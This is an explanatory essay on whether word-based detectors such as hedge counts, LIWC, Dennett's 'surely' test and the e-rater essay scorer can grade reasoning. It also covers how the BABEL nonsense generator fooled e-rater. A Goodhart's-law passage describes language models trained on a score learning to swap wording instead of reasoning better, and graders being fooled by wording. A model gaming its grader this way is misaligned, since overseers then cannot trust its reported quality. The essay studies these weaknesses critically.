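# Can word-based detectors of flawed reasoning be trusted to grade arguments?

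## How a word-based score works and how to test one

A lexical detector scores a text from the words it contains, without interpreting the argument. Most count hedges, which weaken a claim ("might", "perhaps", "it seems"), or certainty words, which strengthen one ("clearly", "surely", "definitely"). Some add a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative a text sounds. Others count connectives such as "because" and "therefore", or measure length. These tools cost little to run, can process millions of texts, and give the same text the same score every time, which human graders do not. Whether they can grade reasoning well depends on whether an argument's wording goes along with its quality. "Quality" covers several properties, and an argument can have some of them without the others.

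### What makes an argument flawed

Informal logic is the branch of philosophy that studies reasoning in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes an argument as an attempt to resolve a disagreement by giving reasons for a point of view. An argument has premises (the reasons), a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. In "small businesses are important because they create good jobs", the word "because" introduces the premise.

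In a 1977 textbook, Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair said that a good argument needs premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and many informal logicians still use these requirements. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) defines a premise as acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. It defines premises as sufficient if together they give enough support to make drawing the conclusion rational. An argument flaw is a failure to meet one of these requirements: a false or unsupported premise, an irrelevant reason, or a conclusion that its reasons do not support.

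Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) point out in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* that many textbook fallacies fit this scheme. A false dichotomy has an unacceptable premise, because a third option exists. Attacking a straw man is irrelevant to the opponent's actual view. A hasty generalisation has insufficient support, because it rests on too few cases.

None of these flaws comes with its own vocabulary. Hoffmann and Catrambone discuss the economist Nicholas Stern's conclusion that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. To support it, the premises have to cover both the net benefits of doing nothing and the net benefits of acting early. If either premise is deleted, any attentive reader can tell that the argument is incomplete, but the words in the remaining sentences don't change.

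Sound arguments can leave out premises too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer." This depends on the unstated premise that George is not very strong, which a reader has to supply before judging the argument. An argument can also have the recognisable form of a fallacy without being flawed. An attack on the speaker's character is usually irrelevant, but when the conclusion rests on a witness's word, a careful listener should ask whether the witness is honest.

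Emotional wording is a similar case. The encyclopedia discusses *Kiya*, a virtual-reality recreation of a domestic abuse case. Its makers used court records and recordings of emergency calls, and designed it to produce intense empathy. If the account is true and the emotion fits what happened, the emotional force is not a flaw, but a sentiment score would presumably put the text at the negative end of the scale.

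### Soundness, truth and persuasion

Formal logic has a stricter standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of its examples, the premises are that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold can travel in time, and the conclusion is that all toasters can travel in time. The argument is valid, but it is unsound because its premises are false.

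An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. During his papacy the premises and the conclusion were all true, but the argument is invalid because other people live at the Vatican too. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore does not refute its conclusion.

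The main reason to prefer the acceptable-relevant-sufficient criteria is that validity is a poor standard for everyday reasoning. Strong inductive arguments, which make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, are not valid. Some valid arguments are useless, such as one that Hoffmann and Catrambone repeat: "Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, therefore Marie Curie was a physicist."

Persuasiveness is a separate property. It is how far an argument moves its audience, whether or not the argument is sound, and it depends partly on how stubborn or gullible the audience is. Researchers on argument quality often distinguish these properties by rating logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. Dialectical quality is how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, language models compare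 pairs of arguments on each of the three.

The distinctions matter when choosing what to check a score against. The ideal is ground truth, an independent fact such as a known answer or whether an event happened. But whether a forecast came true is evidence about the truth of a conclusion, and readers' votes are evidence about persuasiveness. Only a judgement of the premises and the inference is direct evidence about flaws in the reasoning. If a word-based detector agrees well with readers' votes, that may just mean that readers like the wording it counts.

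Experts also disagree when they judge arguments. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts rated posts on 15 dimensions of quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three had written the paper together, so they presumably shared an understanding of the terms. Hoffmann and Catrambone got "good" to "very good" agreement between two coders, but they had trained the coders at length and restricted the criteria to faults that do not depend on the assessor's values or background beliefs. Disagreement among the people who label arguments limits how closely any detector can match their labels.

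### Building a detector

A lexical detector needs a list of words, rules for matching them, some treatment of negation, and a formula that turns the count into a rate. A recent example is about as simple as they come. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four language models assign blame in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. They wanted to measure how confident the models' explanations sounded. Their confidence markers include "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", and their uncertainty markers include "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly". The score is

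$$\frac{\text{confidence markers} - \text{uncertainty markers}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

so that assertive texts come out positive and tentative ones negative. This is a measure of tone. To turn it into a grader of reasoning, one has to add the assumption that confident wording goes with good reasoning, or that it goes with bad.

Even the matching rules cause errors. A rule that matches any word beginning with "certain" catches "certainly" and "certainty", but also the "certain" in "a certain Mr Jones". A rule that ignores capital letters counts the month of May as a hedge.

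Negation is harder to handle. Suppose the detector ignores a certainty word whenever "not", "never" or a word ending in "n't" appears in the three words before it. This rule works for "the trial does not clearly show a benefit". But in "the drug is not cheap but clearly works", it makes the detector ignore a real expression of confidence. The rule also misses the negation in "nobody who read the report thinks the drug clearly works", so the detector counts that sentence as confident. Adding "nobody" to the list and widening the window fixes that sentence but causes more errors of the "not cheap" kind.

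Even with every word matched correctly, the score can rank arguments the wrong way round. Here is a sound argument with hedges in it:

> All whales, it seems, are mammals. All mammals, it appears, breathe with lungs. So perhaps all whales breathe with lungs.

And a confident one that is invalid:

> Clearly, all whales breathe with lungs. It is obviously true that dolphins breathe with lungs. So dolphins are definitely whales.

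Each has 20 words. The sound argument contains three uncertainty markers ("seems", "appears", "perhaps") and no confidence markers, so it scores −15. The invalid one contains three confidence markers and scores +15. A grader that rewards confidence puts the invalid argument 30 points ahead. (Its conclusion happens to be true, since zoologists class dolphins as toothed whales, but the reasons do not establish it. Put seals in place of dolphins and both premises stay true while the conclusion becomes false.)

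Reversing the sign, so that certainty counts against an argument, gets this pair right. But the reversed score gets the pair wrong if the sound argument has the certainty words and the invalid one has the hedges, even though the reasons in both are unchanged.

### LIWC

Twenty words is a tiny sample, and the makers of LIWC, the best-known dictionary program, would object to it. LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, came out of psychological research in the 1990s on the links between health and language. The current version, LIWC-22, has more than 100 dictionaries for categories such as anger, affiliation and cognitive processes. The program compares each word of a text with the dictionaries and reports the percentage in each category. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech in which 50 words relate to positive emotion and 10 to affiliation, so the program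 reports 5.0% and 1.0%. An earlier version's categories for tentative and certain language inspired van Nuenen and Sachdeva's score.

LIWC's makers call it a "relatively crude instrument" and advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words. They also defend counting words out of context. "Mad" is in the anger dictionary, for example, though "he's mad for her" expresses joy. But a joyful author will tend to use other positive words and few other angry ones, so the mistake should hardly matter over a long text. This argument is reasonable for random errors, but it doesn't hold where a whole community uses a word in a sense that the dictionary lacks, because a longer text will then repeat the same mistake.

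In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, Hunter and Grant (2025) checked LIWC's output by hand on 2,771 words written by eight users of a white nationalist forum. For 15 categories, they calculated precision, the share of the program's matches that belonged in the category, and recall, the share of words belonging in the category that the program found. Precision for auxiliary verbs was 49.6%, with 139 of 280 matches correct, largely because the program treated every "have" and "be" as an auxiliary. For anger, all ten matches were correct, but the program missed another 14 words, so recall was 41.7%. The dictionary for the power category included "battle" but not "fight". The program also cannot distinguish "happy" from "not happy".

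The sample is small, and Hunter and Grant were looking for failures. The category closest to reasoning, words about thinking, did well, with 98.5% precision and 88.5% recall. So a dictionary can be quite good at finding the words it is meant to find, but those words may have nothing to do with flaws. The whale arguments contained no ambiguous words, and the ranking was still wrong.

### Hits, misses and base rates

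Suppose a batch of 1,000 arguments contains 200 flawed ones. The base rate of flaws is then 20%. A detector flags 60% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones, which sounds respectable. The counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 280 flags, of which only 120 (43%) are correct, and it misses 80 flaws. A teacher who trusted the flags would wrongly mark down 160 students. Overall, the detector classifies 760 arguments correctly, or 76%. Plain accuracy is a bad measure when flaws are rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 80%, while catching no flaws.

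The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, avoids this trap by using all four cells of the table. It summarises yes-or-no predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Multiply the two kinds of correct decision (120 × 640), subtract the product of the two kinds of error (160 × 80), and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{120 \times 640 - 160 \times 80}{\sqrt{280 \times 720 \times 200 \times 800}} \approx 0.36$$

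The detector that never flags anything gets 0 by convention.

Correlation, written r, shows how closely two measures move together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Researchers use it mostly when both measures come in degrees, such as a hedge rate and a quality rating. Here both are yes-or-no, and coding "flawed" and "flagged" as 1 and their opposites as 0 gives the same 0.36. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, here about 13%.

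AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random flawed argument above a random sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the detector flags only the flawed argument in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of such pairs and flags both or neither in another 44%, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but misleading about how well they would work in practice. If only 50 of the 1,000 arguments had flaws, the same detector would raise 30 correct flags and 190 false ones. Its AUROC would still be 0.70, but its MCC would fall to about 0.21, and fewer than one flag in seven would be correct.

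In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in answers from the Llama 2 family of language models. The count was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53. A measure of how much the meaning varied when the model answered the same question repeatedly did better, at 0.69 for the models trained on human feedback. Yet the same hedge count picked out roughly half of the unanswerable questions. Llama 2 is an old model, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but the general point still applies that a single word count can be useful on one test and nearly worthless on another.

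### Three tests

A score meant to grade reasoning has to track real flaws, even on new material and even when authors write to get a good score.

A score tracks flaws if it agrees with ground truth, or with careful labels when ground truth isn't available, more than guessing would. The sharpest test changes either the wording or the reasons and keeps the other fixed. The score should stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when only the reasons are damaged. The formula that scored the whale arguments fails both tests, and would fail them for any argument.

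A score can pass on one collection of texts and fail on the next because it relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right label in one dataset but isn't what makes the label right. Suppose the weaker students in a set of school essays happen to write "maybe" a lot. A detector tuned on those essays will treat hedges as signs of flaws. It may well then flag the best medical papers, because careful authors hedge when their evidence is limited.

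Tone also shifts with how a case is presented. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote their disputes in the third person without changing the underlying conflict, the models' explanations became more confident by 0.082 markers per 100 words. That is less than one extra marker per thousand words, though it was the largest shift from any rewrite they tried. Some of the shift may reflect changed opinions, since 27.3% of the verdicts also flipped. Either way, a detector calibrated on first-person stories would have the wrong baseline for the third-person versions.

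The last test concerns Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for once people or systems optimise it. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 arguments, the writers of the 120 flagged flawed arguments learn which words trigger the flag and replace them without fixing the reasoning, while the writers of sound arguments change nothing. The detector now raises 160 flags, all on sound arguments, and misses all 200 flawed ones. Its MCC drops from 0.36 to about −0.22, which makes a flag weak evidence of good reasoning.

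This kind of optimisation can happen without an author planning it. Training a language model on a score reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing a few adverbs is often easier than reasoning better. The text at risk includes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The grader may be an AI judge (a language model that scores or compares texts on request) or a process reward model (a model trained to score each step of a chain of thought). Either may have learned to rely on wording, even though neither is a word list. Scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more knowledgeable or capable system, faces the same difficulty, because a judge who cannot check the substance of an argument must rely mostly on its wording.

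## Dennett's "surely" test and the counting of certainty words

To read argumentative essays quickly, the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett searched the text for "surely" and checked each occurrence. He described this trick in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, in a passage that The Dish's *To Be Sure* reprints. He wrote that the word is often as good as a blinking light at a weak point in the argument.

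Dennett reasoned that an author who was certain all readers agreed with a claim would have little reason to mention it. "Surely" tends to go with claims that the author believes and hopes readers will grant, but isn't certain they all accept. The author asserts such a claim to save the time of arguing for it. Dennett thought this was a good place to find a "truism" that isn't true. The test is therefore a way to look for one kind of argument flaw, a premise that needs support and doesn't get any. It doesn't help find irrelevant reasons or conclusions that go beyond their premises.

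Dennett had used the trick long before the book. In the 1990s the philosopher Ned Block wrote that surely it was a biological fact about people, not a cultural construction, that some representations in the brain last long enough to affect memory and behaviour. Dennett had argued for years that biology alone does not guarantee this, and that language may build some of the pathways. Block had used "surely" to assert the premise in dispute, and Dennett told readers to look for a mental block wherever Block used the word. This showed where an argument was missing but didn't settle who was right.

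In his reply to Block, Dennett also uses "surely" himself. In one case, he harmlessly concedes that a critic is surely right about where a disagreement comes from. In another, he writes that surely his opponents would agree that it is sometimes silly to hold out hope for a scientific revelation, which is the sort of nudge his test is meant to catch. Several other uses are in quotations from Block or belong to an objector Dennett imagines. A reader can tell these apart in seconds, but a program that counted the word would attribute them all to Dennett.

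Dennett acknowledges in his book that "surely" marks a weak point in an argument "not always, not even most of the time", which implies that fewer than half of its uses do. In *Heighten Your Sensitivity to Rhetorical Tricks*, a short recorded talk, he first states the rule more strongly, as if every "surely" marked a weak point, and then concedes that the word is sometimes entirely innocent.

The search can still be worth doing. Suppose an essay has 300 sentences, 12 of which contain a weak point, and "surely" appears in four sentences, one of which is among those 12. A quarter of the hits then contain a weak point, compared with 4% of sentences picked at random, and checking four sentences takes a minute. But the search misses the other 11 weak points, so the absence of "surely" is little evidence that an essay is well argued.

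### Lists of alarm words

Dennett also warns about "rather", as in "it is not the case that X, but rather Y", because the phrase can suggest that there are only two options when there is a third. Philosophy Now's review, *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C Dennett*, lists the "surely" warning as the tenth of the book's 77 tools, just before a warning that rhetorical questions work in much the same way. *The "you-can-just" alarm*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, mentions similar alarms for "emergence", "by definition", "scientific", "rational" and "merely".

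In 2014 a LessWrong user set up a browser to highlight suspicious words automatically, using regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The user reported that this hadn't had the intended effect, but was slightly more useful than annoying. "Rather" was a nuisance because the pattern could not distinguish uses that introduce a false choice from uses like "rather cold". The user asked the forum for signs of sloppy thinking that a regular expression can reliably catch.

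One of the better suggestions was "always tend to", which sounds as strong as "always" but commits the author only to "tend to". Another was "may be the case", suggested by a commenter who objected to authors mentioning a serious weakness in a plan and then moving straight on to an unrelated benefit. An invented example is "It may be the case that the bridge will collapse, but it will shorten the drive to work." The same commenter noted that the phrase can also appear in an honest list of possibilities. Telling the two uses apart requires knowing whether the second half answers the first, which no search pattern can check. The original poster's candidate, "in saying X, she is Y", has the same problem, because it catches writers who have evidence for the attitude they attribute to someone as well as writers who don't.

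### From a pointer to a grade

A reader can use all these patterns to find sentences to check and then judge each one, so a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. When the number of hits becomes the grade, nobody checks the sentences, and false alarms lower the mark. Deleting "surely" also removes the hit, though a reader can still find the bare assertion.

A grader also has to decide whether certainty words should raise or lower a grade. Dennett's test treats them as a warning, but confident wording can be a good sign. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* used 299 preregistered replications, in which researchers fix their plan in advance and then repeat an earlier study to see whether the result holds up. It reports that the wording of the original article helped predict the outcome, even after controlling for the design, the results and the authors. Articles whose findings held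 up tended to use confident, detailed and complex language, so a grader that took off marks for sounding sure would probably have marked down the more reliable articles. This doesn't contradict Dennett, since an author can report a solid result confidently without asking readers to take anything on trust. The study is also only indirect evidence about grading arguments, because a replication tests a finding.

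Deciding which words belong on these lists takes more judgement than their users may expect. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of medical notes, merged two earlier collections of hedging terms into a list of 536. Three reviewers then labelled each term. They judged that 386 made a statement less certain, while more than a quarter were not hedges: 46 made a statement *more* certain ("definitely", "always") and 104 did neither ("conclusion", "atypical").

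Normal use of hedges also differs between fields. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields, but less often in the journals *Electronics* and *Fractal and Fractional*. This may be because writers need fewer hedges in formal mathematics. If so, a raw hedge count would partly measure how mathematical a paper is.

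People still use such counts. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) tracks how confident language models sound over several rounds of discussion, using lists of 65 certainty expressions and 70 hedges. The certainty list includes "must", which can also express obligation.

### Chen's 85 interviews

In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) tested this kind of measure directly on 85 YouTube interviews with four public commentators: Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates; Cathie Wood, a technology investor; Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist; and Peter Zeihan, a geopolitical analyst known for predicting the collapse of the global order. A language model removed the interviewers' words from the transcripts, leaving 32,625 sentences.

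Chen first used word lists, counting negative words ("crisis", "collapse", "debt"), certainty words ("absolutely", "clearly", "never", "everyone") and hedges ("maybe", "might", "risk") to calculate a score for each speaker and month. Then a language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, classified every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and separately as emphatic, hedged or neutral. Chen calculated the share of sentences in each class for each month. The table shows how strongly negative talk correlated (r) with certainty and with hedging from month to month.

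| Speaker | Months | Word lists: negative and certain | Word lists: negative and hedged | Model: negative and certain | Model: negative and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.206 | 0.296 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | 0.797 | −0.514 | 0.679 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.876 | 0.063 | 0.875 |
| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | 0.883 | −0.223 | 0.722 |

By the word lists, all four speakers seem to become more certain as they become gloomier. Rogoff's figure is nearly the same as Zeihan's, which is strange because one would expect an academic economist to hedge. Under the model's classification, none of the four figures for certainty differs significantly from zero, but the speakers hedge more in negative months, clearly so for everyone except Dalio.

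Chen concludes that the word lists had picked up people's habit of using words like "never" and "absolutely" when they discuss serious topics such as war and debt, however confident they are.

### How a counter hears certainty in doubt

To see where the counts went wrong, Chen looked at the 547 Dalio sentences with at least one certainty word. The model classified 324 as emphatic, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral, so about 41% of the hits were false by the model's standard. Chen sorts the causes into three failure modes and illustrates them with five sentences.

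The first is syntactic blindness: the counter ignores how words combine. Dalio said he could be "relatively confident of some things, but never absolutely totally confident". The counter recorded three certainty words in this statement about the limits of his confidence: "never", "absolutely", and a "certain" from earlier in the sentence, where he had said that his bets were "not the certain bets". Chen's program did have a negation rule to keep "not stable" from counting as good news, but it applied only to positive and negative words. Weaker modifiers cause the same problem. When Dalio called his measures "sort of clear", the counter recorded "clear".

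Polysemy blindness, the failure to separate the meanings of one word, is the same as the "certain Mr Jones" problem. In a sentence about getting more muscular, the counter scored "a certain body" and "to a certain degree" as two signs of conviction. The sentence also contains "maybe" twice, and "maybe" is on Chen's list of hedges, so a score that subtracted hedges from certainty words would have been zero.

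Chen's last category, categorical absence, covers expressions that soften a claim but are on no list. Dalio thought that whoever won the technology war would win "almost everything". "Everything" was counted as a certainty word, but "almost" and the "I think" at the start of the sentence were not counted as hedges. One could add "I think" to the list of hedges, but it applies to everything that follows, and in another example the sentence is 202 words long.

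Chen argues that any method that counts words without regard to their order will fail in these ways. That is right in principle, but Chen's word list makes the problem look worse than it has to be. van Nuenen and Sachdeva use a shorter list, without "never", "everyone", "everything", "certain" or "clear", and they ignore a match that closely follows a negation. Their rules avoid the false alarms, finding no certainty in the parts of the five sentences that Chen prints. But they find hedging only in the sentence with "maybe" and miss it in the other four, which the model also classed as hedged.

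### How much the correlations show

The sentence errors are easy to verify by reading. The correlations need more caution, starting with the formula behind the word-list scores. As Chen prints it, the monthly score for a category is

$$\frac{\text{matches in the month} \times 30{,}000 \times \text{interviews in the month}}{\text{characters in the month}}$$

Matches divided by characters is already a rate, so multiplying by the number of interviews raises every score in months with more interviews. Suppose a speaker always uses 20 negative words and 10 certainty words per 30,000 characters, and every interview is that long. A month with one interview scores 20 and 10, while a month with five scores 100 and 50. The two scores are perfectly correlated even though the speaker talks the same way throughout.

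All four speakers averaged more than one interview per month in their samples, and Dalio gave five in January 2026 alone. If the calculations followed the printed formula, some of the correlation comes from the interview schedule. This would also help explain why the word lists showed negative talk correlating with hedging about as strongly as with certainty, and why the four speakers' results were so similar.

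Chen repeated the analysis with the certainty words from LIWC and with a list by the linguist Ken Hyland, and got correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. That rules out a quirk of one word list, but the formula could still be responsible if all three lists went through it. The model's figures don't have this problem because they are plain shares of sentences, so the drop from 0.851 to 0.206 reflects a change of arithmetic as well as the switch from word lists to a model. Separating the two effects would require the data, which Chen plans to release once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

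The lists also include ordinary economic terms. "Debt", "inflation" and "tariff" count as negative, and "risk" counts as a hedge, so an economist who calmly explains the risks of public debt will score as both gloomy and tentative.

The correlations also rest on few months of data. Dalio's 0.206 is based on 21 months, and its standard 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.59. Rogoff's 0.063 is based on ten months, and its interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.67. So the model's results are compatible with no link between gloom and certainty, and also with a fairly strong one. Chen writes that the correlation reverses for Wood and Zeihan, but two negative figures of this size can't support that claim.

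The standard of comparison is itself a language model. No human coders labelled the sentences, and nobody checked the transcripts or the removal of the interviewers' speech by hand. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* raises the worry that a model asked to judge certainty may rely on hedges or on the topic. It leaves open which cue its own model used, so the same doubt applies to Chen's model. A model that reads "never absolutely" correctly could still make the word counter's mistake to a lesser degree.

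Chen did compare Doubao with a second model, GPT-5.4, on ten random samples of 100 sentences, but the comparison didn't replicate the main finding that negative talk goes with hedging. Within the samples, the correlation between a sentence's being negative and its being hedged was close to zero, at 0.007 for one model and 0.013 for the other. Negative sentences were slightly more likely to be *emphatic*, at 0.183 and 0.124. This is compatible with the monthly results, because a month can be both gloomier and more tentative without the gloomy sentences being the tentative ones. Chen takes the two models' similar average correlations as confirmation of the main finding, but similar averages also don't show that the models gave the same labels to the same sentences.

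Only the narrower result holds up. About four in ten of the sentences that the word list marked as certain did not sound certain to a reader that takes account of context. That is a serious error rate for a measure of tone. Chen's study also doesn't show whether the list can measure reasoning, because Chen never checked whether the commentators' arguments were good, or whether their forecasts came true, as researchers have done with other forecasters.

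### Measuring force against support

Whether an author sounds surer than the evidence allows might be a better question than how sure the author sounds. Bakhshi (2026) tries to quantify this in *Saying More Than They Know*. One illustration compares two claims. The first, "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory", is modest and names a kind of evidence. The second, which no single body of evidence could justify, says that "without question" lack of sleep destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned, with consequences "nothing short of profound".

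The method goes beyond a word list. A language model reads each text and marks three kinds of feature. Rhetorical devices include rhetorical questions and the tricolon, a run of three parallel phrases. "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of confidence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". "Performed" hesitancy sounds uncertain without doing either. With each count divided by the number of sentences, the main score is

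$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{rhetorical devices} \times \text{performed hesitancy}}{\text{genuine markers} + 1}$$

and a high score is supposed to mean that the rhetoric exceeds the support.

The formula doesn't do this very well. A text with no performed hesitancy scores zero, the best possible mark, however sweeping its claims. The overblown sentence about sleep seems to contain none, in which case it would get that mark. The score doubles when performed hesitancy doubles, but genuine markers have little effect on it. Experts averaged 0.283 genuine markers per sentence and non-experts 0.182, but because the formula adds 1 to the denominator, that difference changes the score by only about 8%.

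Bakhshi tested the score on 225 argumentative texts: 75 by experts, 75 by non-experts, and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average score was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for the models. The difference between experts and non-experts was too small to distinguish from chance. The models used almost twice as many tricolons as the experts (7.1 per text against 3.7), fewer than half as many rhetorical questions, and twice as much performed hesitancy.

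The test was whether the score separates kinds of author, and it does, to a degree. Nobody rated the arguments as sound or flawed. A careful argument by a language model would tend to score worse than a careless one by a columnist, because models often write lists of three. Some of the difference may also come from the instructions, since Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. A language model did the marking, without a formal check against human coders. The "support" in the score also depends on wording, so "some studies suggest" counts as a genuine marker whether or not the studies exist.

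## Essay-scoring machines and the nonsense essays that passed

Testing companies have scored students' essays by computer for decades, which gives students a strong reason to write whatever the computer scores highly. The best-documented scoring program is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used since 1999. ETS runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance exam for graduate schools, and GRE essays get one score from e-rater and another from a human rater.

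### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

Programs of this kind do not read essays, as Attali and Burstein (2006) acknowledge in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. They measure things that tend to accompany good writing. The version that Attali and Burstein describe has ten features:

| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors of each kind, relative to the number of words |
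| Organisation | How much of a standard five-paragraph essay is present: an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion |
| Development | The average length of these parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | How closely the words match those in earlier essays at each score level |

The program puts the features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and adjusts the result to have the same mean and spread as human scores. The weights usually come from regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of features that best predicts the human scores. Organisation and development generally get the largest weights, while the topic vocabulary features together get about 15%.

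Essay length has a strong influence on the two heaviest features. In a later version, which Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, organisation is the logarithm of the number of discourse units (parts such as a main point or a conclusion), and development is the logarithm of their average length. Logarithms add up as follows:

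$$\log(\text{number of units}) + \log(\text{average length}) = \log(\text{total length})$$

So if the units cover the whole essay and the formula weights the two logarithms equally, the logarithms together measure only the essay's length. With unequal weights, how the essay divides into units also matters, but adding another unit of average length still raises the score.

### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

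Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays, each with scores from two human raters. In nine of the ten sets of essays, e-rater agreed with the second rater at least as well as the first rater did. The exception was the GMAT argument task, in which business school applicants criticise a short argument.

Attali and Burstein themselves warn against relying on such figures. They point out that a program that measured only length would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and that nobody should call it valid. Students who reason well also tend to write more and make fewer mistakes, so a program can predict their marks from length and spelling without measuring their reasoning.

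Attali and Burstein prefer a test of consistency. Almost 2,000 school students wrote two essays each, and e-rater's scores for the two correlated at 0.59, about the same as the averaged scores of two human raters (0.58). This is good evidence that e-rater measures something stable about a student. But it doesn't show that e-rater measures reasoning, because students who write long essays or spell badly probably do so every time.

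Other developers have openly acknowledged that automated scoring is not good at judging the logic of an argument or whether its ideas are well founded. A group that included senior staff at ETS and at Pearson, another testing company, wrote this in a 2010 statement. Les Perelman, who directed a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and is the best-known critic of these systems, quotes the statement in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), a report on plans to use automated scoring in Australian schools.

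### BABEL

ETS had looked for weaknesses in e-rater early on. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high, and one way to do it was to repeat the same paragraphs over and over. A decade later, Perelman wrote an essay in answer to a question about the cost of college, blaming greedy teaching assistants with private jets and film roles. *Time* reported that e-rater gave the essay the highest possible score.

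Defenders of automated scoring replied that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. To test this claim, Perelman and three students, Louis Sobel, Milo Beckman and Damien Jiang, wrote an essay-generating program in 2014 that was less intelligent than any student. They called it the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL.

BABEL takes up to three topic words and generates random sentences from grammatical patterns, adding synonyms of the topic words and many long, rare words. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman prints the opening of an essay about careers, which includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" An essay about snow and holidays contains the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The two essays use the same sentence patterns with different words, both in these questions and in statements that something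 "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" something else.

Perelman submitted BABEL essays to an ETS practice website, where e-rater scored them from 1 to 6. His published table has 38 scores, with an average of 5.3:

| e-rater score | Number of essays | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 896–998 |
| 5 | 18 | 558–998 |
| 4 | 4 | 481–536 |

None of these essays meant anything, so differences in reasoning can't explain the differences in score. The four shortest essays got the four lowest scores. Another essay, which was 1,071 words long, got a zero and a warning that it was too long to score accurately. Perelman says that IntelliMetric, a rival program from Vantage Technologies, also gave BABEL's essays high scores, but the table covers only e-rater.

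In the GRE's scoring guide, a 4 is for a competent analysis that conveys its meaning with acceptable clarity. But these were practice scores, and in the real exam a human would also have read the essays.

Graders that learn their own features from scored essays also had trouble with BABEL. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two neural networks, which gave one BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30. The stricter network took off marks for rare words such as "legerdemain", BABEL's best-known trick, but still gave the nonsense essay more than half marks.

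### ETS's detector

ETS replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 topics from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave many of them a 3. Cahill and colleagues wrote that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

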